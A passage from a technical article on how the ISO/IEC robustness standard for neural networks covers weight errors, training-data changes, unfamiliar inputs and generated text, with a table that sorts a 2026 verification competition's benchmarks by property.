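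At (20, 1), f is also 2, and the decision tolerates the same changes to the input as at (2, 1). But the weights now multiply a larger number, so the lowest possible f is 2 − 42w, and an error of 0.024 in each weight is enough to change the decision. Stability under changes to the input is therefore a poor guide to stability under errors in the weights. Part 2's definition covers only changes to the input, so it excludes robustness to errors in the weights. Ladner and colleagues list weight perturbations and fairness among the capabilities of NNV, but none of the competition benchmarks they describe tests either.

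Robustness to changes in the training data is even harder to cover. A network has this property at x0 if replacing or removing up to k training examples would not change its decision there. This depends on the training procedure, which a tool cannot analyse from the finished network alone. The Part 3 draft suggests leaving out one example at a time, retraining the network and measuring how much its performance fluctuates. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, this takes 60,000 training runs, and leaving out every possible pair would take 1.8 billion. The check can also miss changes to individual decisions, because average performance can stay constant when they change.

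### Unfamiliar inputs

A network that receives an input unlike anything it was designed for should ideally recognise this and abstain. With ⊥ again standing for "no answer", the claim is

for every x outside D, N(x) = ⊥.

The claim that a network returns ⊥ on every input outside its domain has the form of a stability claim. But Part 2 defines a domain as the inputs on which the network is meant to work, so this claim concerns only inputs that the domain excludes. For an aircraft's speed and distance, a simple range check separate from the network is enough to identify those inputs. For photographs, nobody has a formula that separates suitable pictures from all other pixel combinations.

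The Part 3 draft does cover this concern. It distinguishes robustness within the intended domain from robustness outside it, and gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany that is given Austrian German. It also allows a system to achieve robustness by detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing control to an operator. Assessors would then test the detector on samples. Abstaining is not always best, since a recogniser that handled most Austrian speakers correctly would be more useful than one that rejected their speech.

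### Generated text

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one to add to the text. Researchers have no settled formula for "the output remains the same" in such a system. If the phrase means identical wording, almost every model will fail, because a small change to the prompt often changes the phrasing. When the model chooses tokens at random, even the same prompt can produce different texts.

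Requiring the same meaning would be closer to what people want, but somebody has to define it. One option is a judge J that classifies each text as acceptable or unacceptable:

for every prompt x in D, J(N(x)) = acceptable.

This is an input-output property, and its reliability depends on the judge, which is often another neural network that can make errors. Another option is to require only that the most probable next token stay the same. That is ordinary classification with the vocabulary as the set of classes, so it fits Part 2's definition of stability exactly. But it doesn't ensure that the full answers agree, because two answers can begin with the same word and then contradict each other.

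Published benchmarks avoid the problem by verifying text classifiers. The safeNLP benchmark covers small networks that could screen messages for a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each sentence has a set of variants with the same meaning, some of them written by a language model. Every variant is converted into a list of 30 numbers, and the smallest box containing these lists is drawn. The property to be verified is that the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box.

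α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and refuting 662. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence, so the refutations don't establish that 662 messages could be reworded to get past the filter. A proof has the opposite gap, because a new paraphrase can fall outside the box. Neither result covers the reply that the chatbot would write.

### Sorting the competition's benchmarks

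The benchmarks in the 2026 competition roughly indicate how much of current verification work the four properties cover. Ladner and colleagues do not classify their 30 benchmarks by property, so the table is an interpretation of their descriptions. A benchmark falls under stability if one decision has to hold, or a number has to stay near an expected value, throughout the domain. Reachability also includes benchmarks with one-step conditions that imply a claim about all later steps.

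| Closest property in Part 2 | Benchmarks | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| stability | 12 | 2,248 |
| sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| relevance | 0 | 0 |
| reachability | 2 | 92 |
| stability for some queries, none for others | 3 | 376 |
| none | 7 | 547 |
| too little information | 6 | 355 |

Most of the stability benchmarks are for image classifiers, but almost half of the queries come from safeNLP alone. The two reachability benchmarks contain the Lyapunov conditions mentioned earlier and certificates that a controlled system will stay within a safe set.

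The seven benchmarks that fit none of the standard's properties are the original, monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmarks, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf, a set of logic puzzles encoded as networks, and a set that compares outputs with randomly chosen limits. The last two exist mainly to test the verification tools. The three mixed benchmarks are one on component life, one on computer systems, and one that rewrites older problems to make them harder.

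Some of these decisions are debatable. One benchmark classified under stability requires a predicted distance to stay within a narrow range, which could equally count as sensitivity. Merging advisories would move some of the ACAS Xu queries to stability. But monotonicity and equivalence would remain outside the standard's definitions on any reasonable reading.

The competition accepts only problems that its query language can express, and that language has no notation for attribution scores, so the zeros do not mean that researchers neglect sensitivity and relevance. Reachability has its own competition, ARCH-COMP. The benchmarks reflect what research groups chose to submit, so the shares don't measure what industry needs.

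### Can a non-exhaustive list omit anything?

ISO/IEC calls the list of properties in Clause 5 non-exhaustive, so Part 2 does not forbid properties that it does not define. The standard's general method works for monotonicity as well as for stability.

Part 2 permits assessors to verify monotonicity but sets no specific requirements for the criterion. One assessor could therefore allow small decreases and another allow none, and both could report that the network is monotonic.

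Some robustness properties missing from the standard are older than it, although ISO/IEC says that new ones may occur "in the future". Researchers had been verifying the ACAS Xu properties for six years when Part 2 appeared, and Clause 5 uses aircraft collision avoidance as an example.

Several of these properties, including fairness and equivalence, are not about robustness, so a robustness standard has good reason to leave them to others. A network can be unfair, or differ from its uncompressed version, and still maintain its performance when conditions change. The same reasoning doesn't apply to altered weights or unfamiliar inputs, because both are changes in conditions under which the network has to maintain its performance. The committee's own draft of Part 3 treats unfamiliar inputs as a robustness problem.
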